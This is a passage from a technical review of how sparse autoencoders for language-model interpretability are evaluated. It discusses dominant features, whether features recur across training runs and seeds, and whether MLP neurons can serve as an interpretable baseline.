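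Automated interpretability scores call for caution because features can become easier to describe while the dictionary as a whole represents the model less faithfully. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared a random selection of training activations with one that favoured activations far apart from each other. The second selection contained longer vectors than usual. It led to less accurate reconstruction but a higher interpretability score in 79% of comparisons.

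### Features with the largest share of the activation

Automated interpretability usually samples features at random, so a feature that rarely fires counts as much as one that fires constantly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that evaluations should give more attention to dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation on an average token. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the 10 most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation.

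Zhang and Wang want features to be atomic interpretable units, which a researcher can use to explain the model without breaking them down further. They derive five requirements for the whole dictionary: no redundant features, no missing concepts, one concept per feature, no dead features and few active features per input. To test the requirement of one concept per feature, they give a language model a feature's description and three texts on which the feature is weakly, moderately and strongly active, and ask it to rank the texts by activation. There are six possible orders, so random guessing succeeds 17% of the time.

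The most dominant quarter of features had an accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This small difference varied by autoencoder design. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, but it was not significant for the gated and JumpReLU autoencoders. Dominant features were also less likely to fire within a single concept in 210 autoencoders on synthetic data, where the concepts are known and the results don't rely on a language model's judgement.

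Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, features in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature.

Features that detect different things can still have nearly the same effect on a model's output. In Pythia-160M, for example, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together, so a test of detection would treat them as separate factors. However, their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the residual stream changed the model's output in almost the same way.

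Dominance measures a feature's share of the activation, not its influence on the output. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but only interventions could establish that.

### Features that recur across training runs

If a feature reflects something in the model, another training run should find it again. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. They matched the features one to one by encoder direction, and separately by decoder direction. A feature had a consistent counterpart if both matchings selected the same partner. It counted as shared if both cosines were also above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

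| Training tokens | BatchTopK, consistent counterpart | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, consistent counterpart | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

At the smaller sizes, reconstruction was already close to that of the version trained on 500 million tokens. One ReLU autoencoder recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. Sparse probing scores also changed little, so neither measure can show whether a dictionary's individual features have stopped changing.

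The high rate of consistent counterparts may be misleading. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently, so they probably began with the same random weights. Decoder directions can stay close to their starting values for some time, so two features may match because they started in the same place, not because they represent the same factor. In one pair with the same number, the feature was described as the word "average" in one run and as mathematical formatting in the other.

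The smallest run, on 5 million activations, may also have been undertrained. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that training used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the full set. If the run stopped there, the low share of recurring features at this size could come from too little training as well as too little data.

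Studies that change only the random seed avoid these problems. Chanin cites one by Paulo and Belrose, in which only about 30% of features recurred across seeds. According to Ghosh and colleagues, later work found that the features that differ between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that do recur. If that is right, different runs capture the same information but divide it among features along different axes. Informativeness would then be similar in every run, while disentanglement, completeness and MCC could vary for the factors in those subspaces. Measuring how much these scores depend on the seed requires more than one run.

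### Neurons as an alternative

A language model's own neurons can also serve as a baseline, and unlike random and supervised baselines, they don't have to be constructed. Recent work suggests that they are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each input, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single computational role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

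AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron's behaviour. Using this description, a language model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The second test is more demanding, because random text is often easy to rule out and the predicted activations have to work inside the model.

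This supports Cammarata's claim, in Goodfire's companion essay of October 2026, that most neurons have one main function. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Their finding is compatible with Cammarata's claim but weaker, since a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

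All three studies concern neurons inside MLP layers. Most of the autoencoders in the tests above work on the residual stream instead, and the studies do not show that its coordinates are understandable.

For autoencoders trained on MLP activations, the MLP neurons are now a serious baseline. A comparison could calculate D, C and I for the neurons and the autoencoder features on the same labelled sentences, using the effective number of units per factor instead of raw completeness because the dictionaries are much larger than the set of neurons. Goodfire's neuron descriptions cannot settle which represents the factors better, because agents wrote them after studying each neuron, whereas a test with known factors fixes the list of factors beforehand.
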